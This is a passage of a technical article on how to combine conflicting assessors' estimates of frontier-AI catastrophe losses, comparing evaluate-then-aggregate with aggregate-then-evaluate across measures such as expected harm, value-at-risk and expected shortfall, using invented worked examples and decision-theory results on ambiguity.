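# Evaluate-then-aggregate and aggregate-then-evaluate for conflicting estimates of AI catastrophe risk

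## Conflicting estimates, harm measures and the two orders of calculation

Evaluate-then-aggregate (ETA) and aggregate-then-evaluate (ATE) are two ways of turning several conflicting estimates of a risk into one number. Under ETA, an analyst computes a separate figure from each estimate and then combines the figures. Under ATE, the analyst first merges the estimates into one and then computes a single figure from it. The names come from *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025), a paper in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, that contains no AI example. The same choice of order arises for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) because competent people disagree about both the chance and the size of a catastrophe. The two orders give the same answer for some measures of harm but can give very different answers for others.

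Several kinds of organisation need such a number. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) lists insurers that price catastrophic exposures, governments that may have to absorb large losses, and AI firms that want to understand their own vulnerabilities. In its proposed process, one team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance underwriters attach probabilities and losses to them, and decision-makers reduce the results to summary statistics. Regulators need something similar whenever they set a limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Because such a limit is a single number, an analyst needs a single number to compare with it.

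Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management standards do not require a single value, and that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. An analyst can lessen this problem by publishing every estimate alongside the summary score. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision weighs the conflicting estimates against each other even if no one writes the weighing down.

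### Two assessors

Suppose that two assessors, A and B, each estimate the financial harm that frontier AI will cause over the next year. An assessor is any person or organisation that supplies an estimate of AI risk. The figures are invented, and they are much cruder than a real estimate would be:

- Assessor A gives a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss, and otherwise no loss.
- Assessor B gives a 0.5% chance of a $1,000 billion loss, and otherwise no loss.

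A and B have each supplied a loss distribution, which lists every possible size of harm with its probability. Either distribution might be right, so each is a candidate distribution. Both put at least 98% on a year without any loss. A thinks a catastrophe is four times as likely as B does, but expects it to be only a tenth as large as B does. Which of them is more pessimistic depends on what the analyst decides to measure.

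### From a distribution to one figure

A harm measure is a rule that turns a loss distribution into one number. Four matter for comparing ETA and ATE.

The simplest harm measure is the exceedance probability, the chance that the loss exceeds a stated amount. Murray and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI build their risk models to support claims of this form, such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages. For a threshold of $50 billion, A's exceedance probability is 2% and B's is 0.5%. For a threshold of $500 billion, A's is zero and B's is still 0.5%.

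Plotting the exceedance probability against the threshold gives a curve for each assessor. A's curve stays at 2% up to $100 billion, B's stays at 0.5% up to $1,000 billion, and each then drops to zero. The curves cross at $100 billion, so neither assessor's distribution is worse than the other's at every threshold. The remaining measures can therefore disagree about which assessor is more alarming. If one curve were above the other throughout, no sensible harm measure would rank the lower one as worse.

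Expected harm is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. For A it is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. For B it is 0.5% of $1,000 billion, or $5 billion. Expected harm also equals the area under the exceedance curve, which is a rectangle for both A and B. Murray and colleagues use this measure too, because they want to make statements such as "expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion" and compare such figures with a threshold set by a regulator or a developer.

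Value-at-risk (VaR) is a measure from finance. At the 99% level, it is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 99% chance of staying at or below. Assessor A puts only 98% on a loss of zero, so A's VaR is $100 billion, the smallest loss at which the total probability reaches 99%. Assessor B puts 99.5% on a loss of zero, so B's VaR is zero. It would also be zero if B had ruled out any loss, even though B's estimate includes a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

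The result is very sensitive to the level. At 95%, both assessors have a VaR of zero. At 99%, A's is $100 billion and B's is zero. At 99.9%, A's is still $100 billion, but B's is $1,000 billion. B's VaR also jumps if the level stays at 99% and B's probability of catastrophe rises slightly, from zero at a probability of 0.99% to $1,000 billion at 1.01%.

Expected shortfall (ES) at the 99% level is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) contrasts it with VaR, which is the minimum loss in those same cases. For A, the worst 1% of cases all lie inside the 2% where the loss is $100 billion, so ES is $100 billion. For B, the catastrophe fills only half of the worst 1%, and the other half consists of years with no loss, so ES is $500 billion. Some authors call ES "average value-at-risk" because it is also the average of VaR over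 every level from 99% upwards. B's VaR is zero up to 99.5% and $1,000 billion beyond it, which again gives an average of $500 billion.

| Harm measure | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $50 billion | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a loss above $500 billion | 0% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| VaR at 99% | $100 billion | $0 |
| ES at 99% | $100 billion | $500 billion |

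B's estimate is more worrying by expected harm and ES, but A's is more worrying by VaR. An analyst therefore can't follow an instruction such as "go with the more cautious assessor" without first picking a measure.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002) observe in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that most definitions of ES in circulation agree when losses vary continuously but can give different values when the distribution has jumps, as B's does. B's VaR is zero, so averaging over losses at least as large as VaR includes every case and gives $5 billion. Averaging only over losses strictly above VaR gives $1,000 billion. Averaging over exactly the worst 1% of cases gives $500 billion, and ES refers to this last definition from here on.

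Acerbi and Tasche were interested in ES because VaR has a known defect. It is not in general "coherent", which means satisfying a short list of consistency requirements. One requirement is that the measure for several dangers together should not exceed the sum of their separate measures. VaR can break this rule. For example, if three independent dangers each have B's distribution, each one alone has a VaR at 99% of zero. But the chance that at least one of them occurs is about 1.5%, which is more than 1%, so the VaR for all three together is $1,000 billion. The version of ES that averages over exactly the worst share of cases does not have this problem.

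Work on AI has made little use of this toolkit so far. Ziosi and colleagues list VaR, ES (under the name CVaR) and S-curves, which are cumulative plots of a distribution, as standard ways to derive a quantitative measure from a distribution of consequences. They report that little research on frontier AI refers explicitly to risk measures, and that some of it gives scores with hardly any explanation of how they were derived. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a risk score, a matrix of probability against impact, a probability distribution, or another adequate form. A and B could both file their estimates as matrix entries, one as 2% against $100 billion and the other as 0.5% against $1,000 billion, and the reader would still have to work out how the two compare.

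### Risk and ambiguity

Within A's estimate, everything uncertain about next year has a probability, but there is no obvious probability that A's figures are right rather than B's. Decision theorists call the first kind of uncertainty risk (uncertainty about what will happen when the probabilities are known) and the second ambiguity (uncertainty about which probabilities are right).

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which exactly 30 are red. An unknown number of the other 60, from 0 to 60, are black, and the rest are yellow. Someone will draw one ball at random. The reader first chooses between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, and then between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow.

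Most people he asked preferred red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that the bet on red wins with a known probability of one third, while the bet on black wins with a probability anywhere from zero to two thirds. In the second choice, "black or yellow" has the known probability, two thirds. Most people therefore preferred the known odds both times, and later experiments have confirmed the pattern.

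No single set of probabilities can account for both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable. Yellow adds the same probability to both sides, so people should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but they choose the opposite. This conflicts with the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, on which a rational person always behaves as though they had settled on one probability for each colour. Ellsberg did not think such people were making a mistake. Many of them, including Savage, kept to their choices after someone pointed out the conflict.

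Ellsberg described ambiguity as a quality of a person's information, "depending on the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". He wrote that one should expect it where, among other situations, individuals' stated expectations differ widely. A's and B's do, and their disagreement is itself a sign that the probabilities are in doubt, apart from anything either says about the chance of a catastrophe.

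The two layers can appear in a single sentence. Murray and colleagues give this example of a result their method could produce: "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". The expected damage is an average over risk, and the 90% reflects uncertainty about the estimate of that average.

The AI case is worse than the urn because A and B may both be wrong, and the truth may not lie between them. With the urn, all 61 possible compositions are known, and one of them must be correct. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can even list all the relevant events for frontier AI, because many possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined. Both orders of calculation start from the candidate distributions the analyst has collected, so neither can correct an omission that all the assessors share.

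### Four bets on the urn

Van Oosten and Wang introduce ETA and ATE with a variant of Ellsberg's urn. It again has 90 balls, 30 of them red, and the remaining 60 are now blue and yellow in unknown proportion. A decision-maker has to rank four options:

- $4 if the ball is red
- $6 if it is blue
- $5 if it is yellow
- $1 whatever happens

The red bet and the sure dollar involve no ambiguity. The blue and yellow bets do, and this is where the two orders part.

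Someone following ETA values each bet one urn at a time. The blue bet is worth nothing if there are no blue balls, pays $6 with a probability of 1 in 90 if there is one, and so on up to 60 blue balls. This gives 61 valuations of the blue bet, and there are another 61 for the yellow bet. Valued by average payoff, the blue bet ranges from $0 to $4 across the urns, and the yellow bet from $0 to about $3.33. The person then combines each set of 61 valuations into one by some rule. Giving every urn equal weight puts the blue bet at $2 and the yellow bet at about $1.67, both above the red bet's $1.33. Taking the worst urn for each bet puts both at zero, below both the red bet and the sure dollar. The two rules start from the same valuations of each urn and differ only in the attitude to ambiguity they express.

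Someone following ATE first settles on one probability for winning the blue bet and one for winning the yellow bet, without valuing any individual urn. These probabilities already include any dislike of ambiguity. Van Oosten and Wang suppose they are 0.25 for blue and 0.28 for yellow. They add up to 0.53, although blue and yellow balls make up two thirds of every possible urn. No possible urn matches these probabilities, and ATE doesn't require one to. The shortfall of about 0.14 reflects the person's reluctance to rely on unknown odds. Someone who enjoyed ambiguity could have probabilities that add up to more than two thirds.

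The second step is to value the resulting distributions according to the person's attitude to ordinary risk. A risk-neutral person looks only at the average payoff. A risk-averse person values each additional dollar less than the one before, which Van Oosten and Wang represent by taking the square root of the prize before averaging.

| Bet | Probability of winning | Average payoff | Average square root of payoff |
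|---|---|---|---|
| $6 on blue | 0.25 | $1.50 | 0.61 |
| $5 on yellow | 0.28 | $1.40 | 0.63 |
| $4 on red | 1/3 | $1.33 | 0.67 |
| $1 for sure | 1 | $1.00 | 1.00 |

The risk-neutral person ranks the bets blue, yellow, red, sure dollar. The risk-averse person ranks them in exactly the reverse order.

Both rankings come from ATE with the same two probabilities, and only the valuation has changed, so the reversal is not a difference between ETA and ATE. The example shows that how a person handles ambiguity is separate from how they handle risk, and that changing the second alone can reverse a ranking. Similarly, in AI risk analysis, agreeing on how to merge A and B resolves very little if the choice between expected harm and ES is still open.

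### The two orders in general form

Let F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ be the candidate distributions, one from each assessor, and let M be the harm measure. Let c be a rule that combines several numbers into one, and D a rule that combines several distributions into one. Then:

ETA = c( M(F₁), M(F₂), …, M(Fₙ) )

ATE = M( D(F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ) )

D outputs the representative distribution, the single distribution on which ATE computes the harm measure. Each formula involves three separate choices: which candidates to admit, which harm measure to use, and which combining rule to use. If all the assessors agree on a distribution F, there is no ambiguity, and any reasonable combining rule returns what they agree on. Both formulas then reduce to M(F), so the order makes no difference.

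The combining rule c works on numbers, while D works on whole distributions, so "the same rule in a different order" is slightly loose. An analyst who reports averaging A and B equally could have averaged their two expected shortfalls or the probabilities they give to each size of loss. Any comparison between ETA and ATE therefore has to begin by pairing a rule for numbers with a rule for distributions, and the size of the gap depends on the pairing.

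Van Oosten and Wang's definition of ATE is broader than the formula. They require only a mapping that assigns a distribution to each option, and the mapping need not start from a list of candidates, as the bare 0.25 and 0.28 in the urn example illustrate. Some of their examples do start from several probability models, including one that averages two models' distributions percentile by percentile. Their definition is also narrower in one way, because they require the measure in the valuation step to change continuously with the distribution. Expected harm and ES meet this requirement, but VaR does not, as B's jump from zero to $1,000 billion demonstrated. VaR therefore falls outside their formal theory, although an analyst can still compute it in either order. They also write about gains where AI risk analysts write about losses, but this changes only the signs.

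Most established models of how people respond to ambiguity are forms of ETA, including those in which a cautious person judges each option by its worst plausible expected value. The main exception is Choquet expected utility, which replaces ordinary probabilities with weights that need not add up to one. Van Oosten and Wang classify it as ATE. They regard ATE as "conceptually just as compelling" as ETA and think the literature has neglected it. They argue for it partly on grounds of simplicity, since the urn takes 61 valuations per bet under ETA and one probability per bet under ATE. This comparison somewhat overstates ATE's advantage, because it counts all of the work for ETA but takes the 0.25 and 0.28 as given for ATE. Van Oosten and Wang add that they cannot say for certain which order better describes how a real person thinks.

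For an analyst with two assessors and a computer, the number of valuations hardly matters, and the main task is the work that the urn example leaves out. If the measure is ES at 99%, an analyst using ETA already has the two inputs, $100 billion from A and $500 billion from B, and needs only a rule for combining them. An analyst using ATE doesn't use those figures, and must instead combine A's 2% chance of losing $100 billion and B's 0.5% chance of losing $1,000 billion into one distribution, then find the average loss in its worst 1%.

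## Averaging the assessors: which harm measures depend on the order

The simplest way to finish the calculation is to give A and B equal weight. Under ETA, the analyst adds the two figures and halves the total. Under ATE, the analyst uses the linear pool, which means averaging the probabilities that A and B give to each size of loss. A's 2% chance of losing $100 billion becomes 1%, because B gives a loss of that size no chance at all. B's 0.5% chance of losing $1,000 billion becomes 0.25% for the same reason. The representative distribution is then:

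- a 98.75% chance of no loss
- a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss
- a 0.25% chance of a $1,000 billion loss

Someone who is about to toss a fair coin to decide whether A or B is right faces the same distribution.

Averaging is the natural place to start because it makes the order irrelevant for some harm measures. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (Mao, Wang and Wu, 2023) instead compares the two orders for an analyst who takes the worst case, and sets averaging aside as suited to other contexts.

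### Expectations

A harm measure is an expectation if it is the average of a fixed score h(x) for every possible loss x, weighted by probability. For expected harm, the score is the size of the loss. For the exceedance probability, the score is 1 if the loss is above the threshold and 0 if it isn't. For expected utility, the standard measure in economics, the score is how good or bad the decision-maker considers the outcome.

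For any measure M of this kind, ETA and ATE agree. Write p(x) for the probability that A gives to a loss of x, and q(x) for the probability that B gives to it. The linear pool gives that loss a probability of ½p(x) + ½q(x), so

M(pool) = Σ h(x) [½p(x) + ½q(x)] = ½ Σ h(x)p(x) + ½ Σ h(x)q(x) = ½M(A) + ½M(B).

The left-hand side is ATE and the right-hand side is ETA. The same argument works for any number of assessors and any weights, as long as the analyst uses the same weights in both orders. For losses that vary continuously, integrals replace the sums.

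This holds for A and B. The pool's expected harm is 1% of $100 billion plus 0.25% of $1,000 billion, or $3.5 billion, which is the average of A's $2 billion and B's $5 billion. The pool's chance of a loss above $50 billion is 1.25%, the average of 2% and 0.5%.

The converse also holds, at least when there are finitely many possible losses. Suppose the two orders agree under a measure M for every set of assessors and every choice of weights. Any distribution is a linear pool of certainties. A's, for instance, puts 98% of the weight on "certainly no loss" and 2% on "certainly $100 billion". M must therefore equal the weighted average of the values it gives to those certainties, which makes it an expectation. Any other measure will make the order matter for at least one panel of assessors, though not necessarily for every panel.

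These results depend on using the linear pool. If the analyst pools probabilities by another rule, such as averaging log odds, even expected harm can depend on the order.

### Certainty equivalents and pass/fail tests

Many practical measures start with an expectation and then do something more to it. That extra step is often enough to break the agreement.

Suppose that a government considers large losses disproportionately bad, and scores each loss by its square. In squared billions of dollars, the expected score is 200 for A, 5,000 for B and 2,600 for the pool. The pool's score must be the average of the other two. Squared dollars are hard to interpret, so an analyst might convert each score back to dollars by taking its square root. The result is a certainty equivalent, the sure loss that the government would consider as bad as the uncertain one. A's is $14.1 billion and B's is $70.7 billion,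 so ETA gives an average of $42.4 billion, whereas the pool's certainty equivalent is $51.0 billion.

The expected score and the certainty equivalent rank all distributions in the same order from mildest to worst, so they express the same attitude to risk. But only one of them makes ETA and ATE agree. Agreement therefore depends on the scale on which the analyst averages, not on the attitude to risk.

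This also matters for the theory, because Van Oosten and Wang use the certainty equivalent for the evaluation step in their formal version of ETA. They show that each attitude to risk has exactly one certainty equivalent, which makes it a convenient standard. An analyst who starts from the assessors' certainty equivalents can still recover the pool's certainty equivalent by squaring each one, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

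A pass/fail test is a cruder measure, and its result also depends on the order. Suppose a regulator allows a system only if its expected harm is at most $4 billion. A's estimate passes and B's fails, so evaluating first produces a tied vote. The pool's expected harm is $3.5 billion, which passes. If the limit were $3 billion, the vote would still be tied, but the pool would fail.

The two orders can still conflict when a third assessor is added to break the tie. If three assessors estimate expected harms of $2 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion, two of the three estimates are below the $4 billion limit, but the pool's expected harm is $5 billion. A majority vote doesn't account for how far each estimate is from the limit. An analyst can avoid the conflict by averaging the three expected harms and applying the limit only to the average.

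### Value-at-risk

The order also matters for VaR, which isn't an expectation either, but neither order consistently gives the higher figure. At the 99% level, A's VaR is $100 billion and B's is zero, so ETA gives $50 billion. The pool's VaR is $100 billion, because its probability of no loss is only 98.75%, below the required 99%. At the 99.6% level, A's VaR is still $100 billion but B's is $1,000 billion, so ETA gives $550 billion. The pool's VaR is still $100 billion, because its probability of a loss of $100 billion or less is 99.75%.

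| Level | A's VaR | B's VaR | ETA (average) | ATE (linear pool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | $100 billion | $0 | $50 billion | $0 |
| 99% | $100 billion | $0 | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| 99.6% | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $550 billion | $100 billion |
| 99.9% | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $550 billion | $1,000 billion |

As the level rises, VaR under ATE is lower than under ETA, then higher, then lower, then higher again. VaR averaged over every level from 0% to 100% equals expected harm, which is the same for both orders, so if ATE gives a higher VaR at some levels, it must give a lower one at others. For ETA, VaR is $50 billion over a band of levels 1.5 percentage points wide and $550 billion over the top 0.5 points, which averages $3.5 billion across all levels. For ATE, it is $100 billion over a band 1 point wide and $1,000 billion over the top 0.25 points, which also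 averages $3.5 billion.

Which order is more cautious for VaR therefore depends on the level. At 99%, ATE gives twice the ETA figure, and at 99.6% it gives less than a fifth of the ETA figure. A regulator could reverse the comparison by changing the level by 0.6 percentage points, with no new evidence about AI.

The disagreement is limited, because the pool's VaR always lies between the lowest and the highest of the assessors' own VaRs. If every assessor gives the loss at least a 99% chance of staying at or below some amount, the pooled chance is also at least 99%, and if they all put that chance below 99%, the pooled chance is below 99% too.

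### Expected shortfall

For ES at 99%, ETA averages A's $100 billion and B's $500 billion to get $300 billion. For ATE, the worst 1% of the pool consists of the 0.25% chance of losing $1,000 billion and another 0.75% in which the loss is $100 billion. The average loss over those cases is $325 billion.

Unlike VaR, the ES of a linear pool is never below the average of the separate ES figures, as *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (Tselishchev, 2019) proves. The proof depends on identifying which cases fall in the pool's worst 1%.

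ETA uses the worst 1% of A's cases and the worst 1% of B's, which includes some years without any loss. ATE uses the worst 1% of the pooled cases, regardless of which assessor they come from. Here, that means the worst 1.5% of A's cases and the worst 0.5% of B's, which average 1%, so more of A's $100 billion losses replace B's years without loss. The pool's ES can't be lower than the average of the assessors' ES, because ATE selects the worst cases without having to take the same share from each assessor.

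A shorter proof uses a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper on reducing the risk of investment portfolios. At the 99% level, their formula for ES is

ES(F) = the minimum over t of { t + 100 × E[max(X − t, 0)] },

where X is the loss, E is the expectation under the distribution F, and t can be any amount of money. At another level β, the factor of 100 becomes 1/(1 − β).

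One way to read the formula is to think of t as a reserve that a government sets aside. Each dollar in the reserve costs a dollar, and each dollar of expected loss beyond the reserve costs a hundred. ES is the total cost under the best choice of reserve. For A and B, the best reserve is always one of the possible losses, so there are only three to check:

| Reserve t | Cost under A | Cost under B | Cost under the pool |
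|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 billion | $500 billion | $350 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $550 billion | $325 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |

The smallest entry in each column is the ES. For any fixed reserve, the cost is an expectation, so the pool's cost in every row is the average of A's and B's. But A's best reserve is $100 billion and B's is zero. ETA averages the costs at each assessor's own best reserve, while ATE uses one reserve for both. The best common reserve is $100 billion, which is ideal for A but costs B $50 billion more than having no reserve. Averaged over the two assessors, that extra $50 billion becomes the $25 billion gap between the two orders.

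The general proof follows the same steps. Write K(t, F) for the cost of reserve t under distribution F. For every t,

K(t, pool) = ½K(t, A) + ½K(t, B) ≥ ½ES(A) + ½ES(B),

because ES(A) is the lowest that K(t, A) can be, and likewise for B. Since this holds for every t, it holds for the t that minimises the left-hand side, where K(t, pool) equals ES(pool). Tselishchev credits an earlier proof by way of this minimum to Pertaia and Uryasev.

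Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps, which A's and B's both have. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to distributions that do. ("Conditional value-at-risk" is another name for ES.)

The two orders give the same ES when a single reserve is best for every assessor. Tselishchev states this condition as the assessors having the same VaR at the chosen level. At 95%, for example, A and B both have a VaR of zero, and both orders give an ES of $70 billion. But at 99.9%, ETA gives an ES of $550 billion and ATE gives $1,000 billion.

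The two orders can give different results even when the assessors report the same ES. Suppose a third assessor, C, gives a 0.1% chance of a $1,000 billion loss and otherwise expects no loss. C's ES at 99% is $100 billion, the same as A's, so their average is also $100 billion. But the worst 1% of their pooled distribution contains a 0.05% chance of losing $1,000 billion and a 0.95% chance of losing $100 billion, which gives an ES of $145 billion. This is higher than either assessor's own figure, which can't happen with VaR. If C's catastrophe were rarer and proportionally larger, the pooled ES would approach $150 billion.

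An analyst needs the full distributions from A and C to find the gap. Someone who saw only the two reported figures would conclude that A and C agree and that the order can't matter.

### The general rule

The proof for ES used only the fact that ES is a minimum of expectations. Any such measure is concave in mixtures, meaning its value for a linear pool is at least the average of its values for the distributions in the pool. Averaging under ATE therefore gives a figure at least as high as averaging under ETA.

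Many cautious measures belong to this group. The certainty equivalent based on squared losses is one, because the square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots. Another is the entropic risk measure, which *Robust risk measures* (Righi and Targino, 2026) gives as an example of concavity in distributions. It scores losses exponentially, averages the scores and then takes a logarithm to return to dollars. If the score multiplies by about 2.7 for every additional $100 billion of loss, ETA gives $237 billion for A and B, and ATE gives $403 billion. The gap is much larger than for ES at 99% because the exponential score gives B's trillion-dollar loss enormous weight, and ETA removes most of that weight by taking the logarithm before averaging across assessors.

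Measures that are convex in mixtures reverse the inequality. For example, a developer might score a system from 0 to 10 on expected financial harm and on expected deaths, and report the worse score. If one assessor's scores are 5 and 1 and another's are 1 and 5, each reports a 5, so ETA gives 5. ATE pools the estimates first, which gives 3 on both scales, so the result is 3. ETA is higher here because it takes each assessor's worst score before averaging.

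VaR is neither concave nor convex in mixtures, so its gap can have either sign.

The result above is compatible with the convexity that ES is known for in finance, because the two concern different kinds of averaging, as Tselishchev explains. ES is convex when an investor averages the losses themselves, for instance by putting half of their money into each of two assets. A bad year for one asset may be a good year for the other, and the ES of the combination is at most the average of the separate ones. A linear pool averages probabilities and leaves the losses unchanged, so disagreement between assessors provides no diversification.

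### Averaging percentiles instead of probabilities

*Quantile averaging*, however, merges distributions by averaging the losses that the assessors assign to each percentile. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes the contrast in terms of a graph of cumulative probability against the size of the loss. The linear pool averages the assessors' curves vertically, and quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

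| Percentiles | A's loss | B's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 98% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 98% to 99.5% | $100 billion | $0 | $50 billion |
| Above 99.5% | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $550 billion |

The representative distribution now has a 98% chance of no loss, a 1.5% chance of a $50 billion loss and a 0.5% chance of a $550 billion loss. Its worst 1% is split evenly between the $50 billion and $550 billion losses, so its ES is $300 billion, equal to the ETA average.

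The two figures match because ES is an average of VaR over a range of levels. ETA averages VaR over those levels for each assessor and then averages across assessors. ATE with quantile averaging takes the same two averages in the opposite order, which doesn't change the result.

The same reasoning applies to spectral risk measures. A spectral measure is a weighted average of VaR over all levels, in which a worse level never gets less weight than a milder one. Expected harm weights every level equally, and ES at 99% spreads all the weight evenly over the top 1%. A fifty-fifty blend of the two is also spectral. Righi and Targino prove that ETA averaging and quantile averaging coincide for the whole class. Swapping the averages doesn't require worse levels to get more weight, so the orders also agree for VaR at a single level, which isn't spectral.

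| Measure | ETA (average) | ATE (linear pool) | ATE (quantile averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Chance of a loss above $500 billion | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| VaR at 99% | $50 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| VaR at 99.6% | $550 billion | $100 billion | $550 billion |
| ES at 99% | $300 billion | $325 billion | $300 billion |

Under quantile averaging, the order doesn't matter for VaR and ES, but it does for exceedance probabilities. No pooling rule can make the order irrelevant for all three measures, because only the linear pool matches the average exceedance probability at every threshold, and under the linear pool the order matters for VaR and ES. To make the order irrelevant, one has to choose the pooling rule to suit the measure, which is difficult if a report needs both an ES and a chance of exceeding some threshold.

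Righi and Targino study a different problem, in which the analyst may have modelled a financial payoff slightly wrongly. They compute the risk measure for every payoff within a certain distance of the original and average the results, with more weight on the closer payoffs. This is ETA with an average, possibly over infinitely many candidates. They then compare this average with the risk measure of the pooled distribution. If the measure is concave in mixtures, which they describe as risk aversion on distributions, the pooled value is an upper bound on the ETA average.

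Their candidates are therefore small variations on a single model, whereas A and B are separate assessors who may share no model at all. The two comparisons with ETA carry over to a panel because they depend only on the candidate distributions and their weights. For two assessors, the comparisons reduce to the arguments already given for A and B. They also show that the ETA average is at least as high as the risk of the original under additional conditions, including that errors are symmetric around the original payoff. This result doesn't carry over, because a panel of AI assessors has no original estimate at its centre and there is no reason to expect the assessors' errors to be symmetric.

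### Losses that no assessor predicted

Forecasters have practical reasons to like quantile averaging. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares it with probability averaging using two bell curves, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks and gives a standard deviation of about 1.08, while averaging the quantiles gives a single bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.375.

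*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022), which combines forecasts from several neural networks, notes that quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool and a variance that is no larger. For A and B, the standard deviation is $39 billion under quantile averaging and $51 billion under the linear pool. *Forecast combinations* explains that part of the linear pool's extra width comes from differences between the individual forecasts' means. It also reports a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging outperformed the linear pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

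That evidence is of limited use for AI catastrophes. Forecasters learn whether a narrower forecast was justified by comparing it with what happens, which nobody can do for a trillion-dollar AI catastrophe that has never occurred. And if the assessors disagree because they have different ideas of how a catastrophe would unfold, the extra width is information that a decision-maker may want to keep.

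The more serious difficulty is that the merged distribution contains losses that A and B both consider impossible. Under quantile averaging, it includes a $50 billion loss and a worst outcome of $550 billion, but not the $100 billion and $1,000 billion losses that they did predict. ETA reaches the same ES of $300 billion without this problem, because it never produces a distribution that anyone could mistake for a forecast.

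For financial losses, an in-between figure may be a reasonable compromise. If A and B had described similar accidents and differed only about the cost, $550 billion might even be more plausible than either extreme. But some harms are all or nothing. Suppose A and B were instead estimating the chance of human extinction, again at 2% and 0.5%, in a world of 8 billion people. Quantile averaging gives a 0.5% chance that everyone dies and a 1.5% chance that 4 billion people die, even though neither assessor has described an event that would kill half of humanity.

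The expected number of deaths is 100 million under both pooling rules, so comparing expected harm would not reveal a problem. But the chance of extinction is 1.25% under the linear pool and 0.5% under quantile averaging, which always gives the panel's lowest estimate of that chance. If one of twenty assessors ruled out extinction, quantile averaging would give it a probability of zero, whatever the other nineteen believed.

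## Cautious aggregation: worst cases and weighted beliefs

Averaging treats the question of whether A or B is right like a coin toss, with known odds. Many people would rather lean towards the more alarming estimate, much as most of Ellsberg's subjects preferred known odds to unknown ones. Under ETA, the analyst builds that caution into the rule that combines the assessors' figures. Under ATE, the analyst adjusts the representative distribution instead, shifting probability towards heavier losses before measuring the risk. Theorists disagree about whether such caution is rational, but they have modelled it precisely for both orders.

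### Caution after evaluation

Hᵢ is the expected harm according to assessor i, which is $2 billion for A and $5 billion for B. Decision theorists have four standard rules for combining such figures cautiously. They usually state these rules for gains, but the versions here are for losses.

| Model | Combined figure | Example for A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | max Hᵢ | – | $5 billion |
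| Alpha-maxmin | α max Hᵢ + (1 − α) min Hᵢ | α = 0.7 | $4.1 billion |
| Smooth ambiguity | φ⁻¹( Σ wᵢ φ(Hᵢ) ) | φ squares, equal weights | $3.8 billion |
| Variational preferences | max (Hᵢ − cᵢ) | penalty c of $2 billion on B, none on A | $3 billion |

A government that considers large losses disproportionately bad can score each loss before taking the expectation, then apply the same formulas to the expected scores.

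Maxmin expected utility judges each option by its worst case. In the version for gains, which gives the rule its name, a person picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Banks already do something similar. Mao and colleagues describe how international rules on market risk require banks to evaluate their losses under several stressed scenarios and combine the results using a worst-case approach.

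The rule got its theoretical foundation in 1989, when Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived it from conditions on a person's choices. They proved that anyone who meets the conditions behaves as though taking the worst case over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members, so a set that includes A and B also includes their linear pools.)

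One of the conditions is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who finds two options equally good should like a mixture of them at least as much. Suppose one safety plan costs $10 billion if A is right and nothing if B is right, while another costs nothing if A is right and $10 billion if B is. Doing half of each costs $5 billion whoever is right. Gilboa and Schmeidler also require certainty independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option leaves the person's preference between them unchanged if the third has a constant outcome. The classical independence axiom requires this for every third option. That is too strong for someone who dislikes ambiguity, because an ambiguous third option might offset the uncertainty in one of the two options but not the other.

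In their setting a mixture is a lottery over the two options, so the government would toss a coin to choose between the plans. Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, distinguish this from doing half of each. Tossing a coin replaces ambiguity with ordinary chance, whereas splitting the money secures an outcome. Whether the toss protects anyone depends on whether the government averages over it before or after considering who is right. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, place this separate question of order in a wider family.

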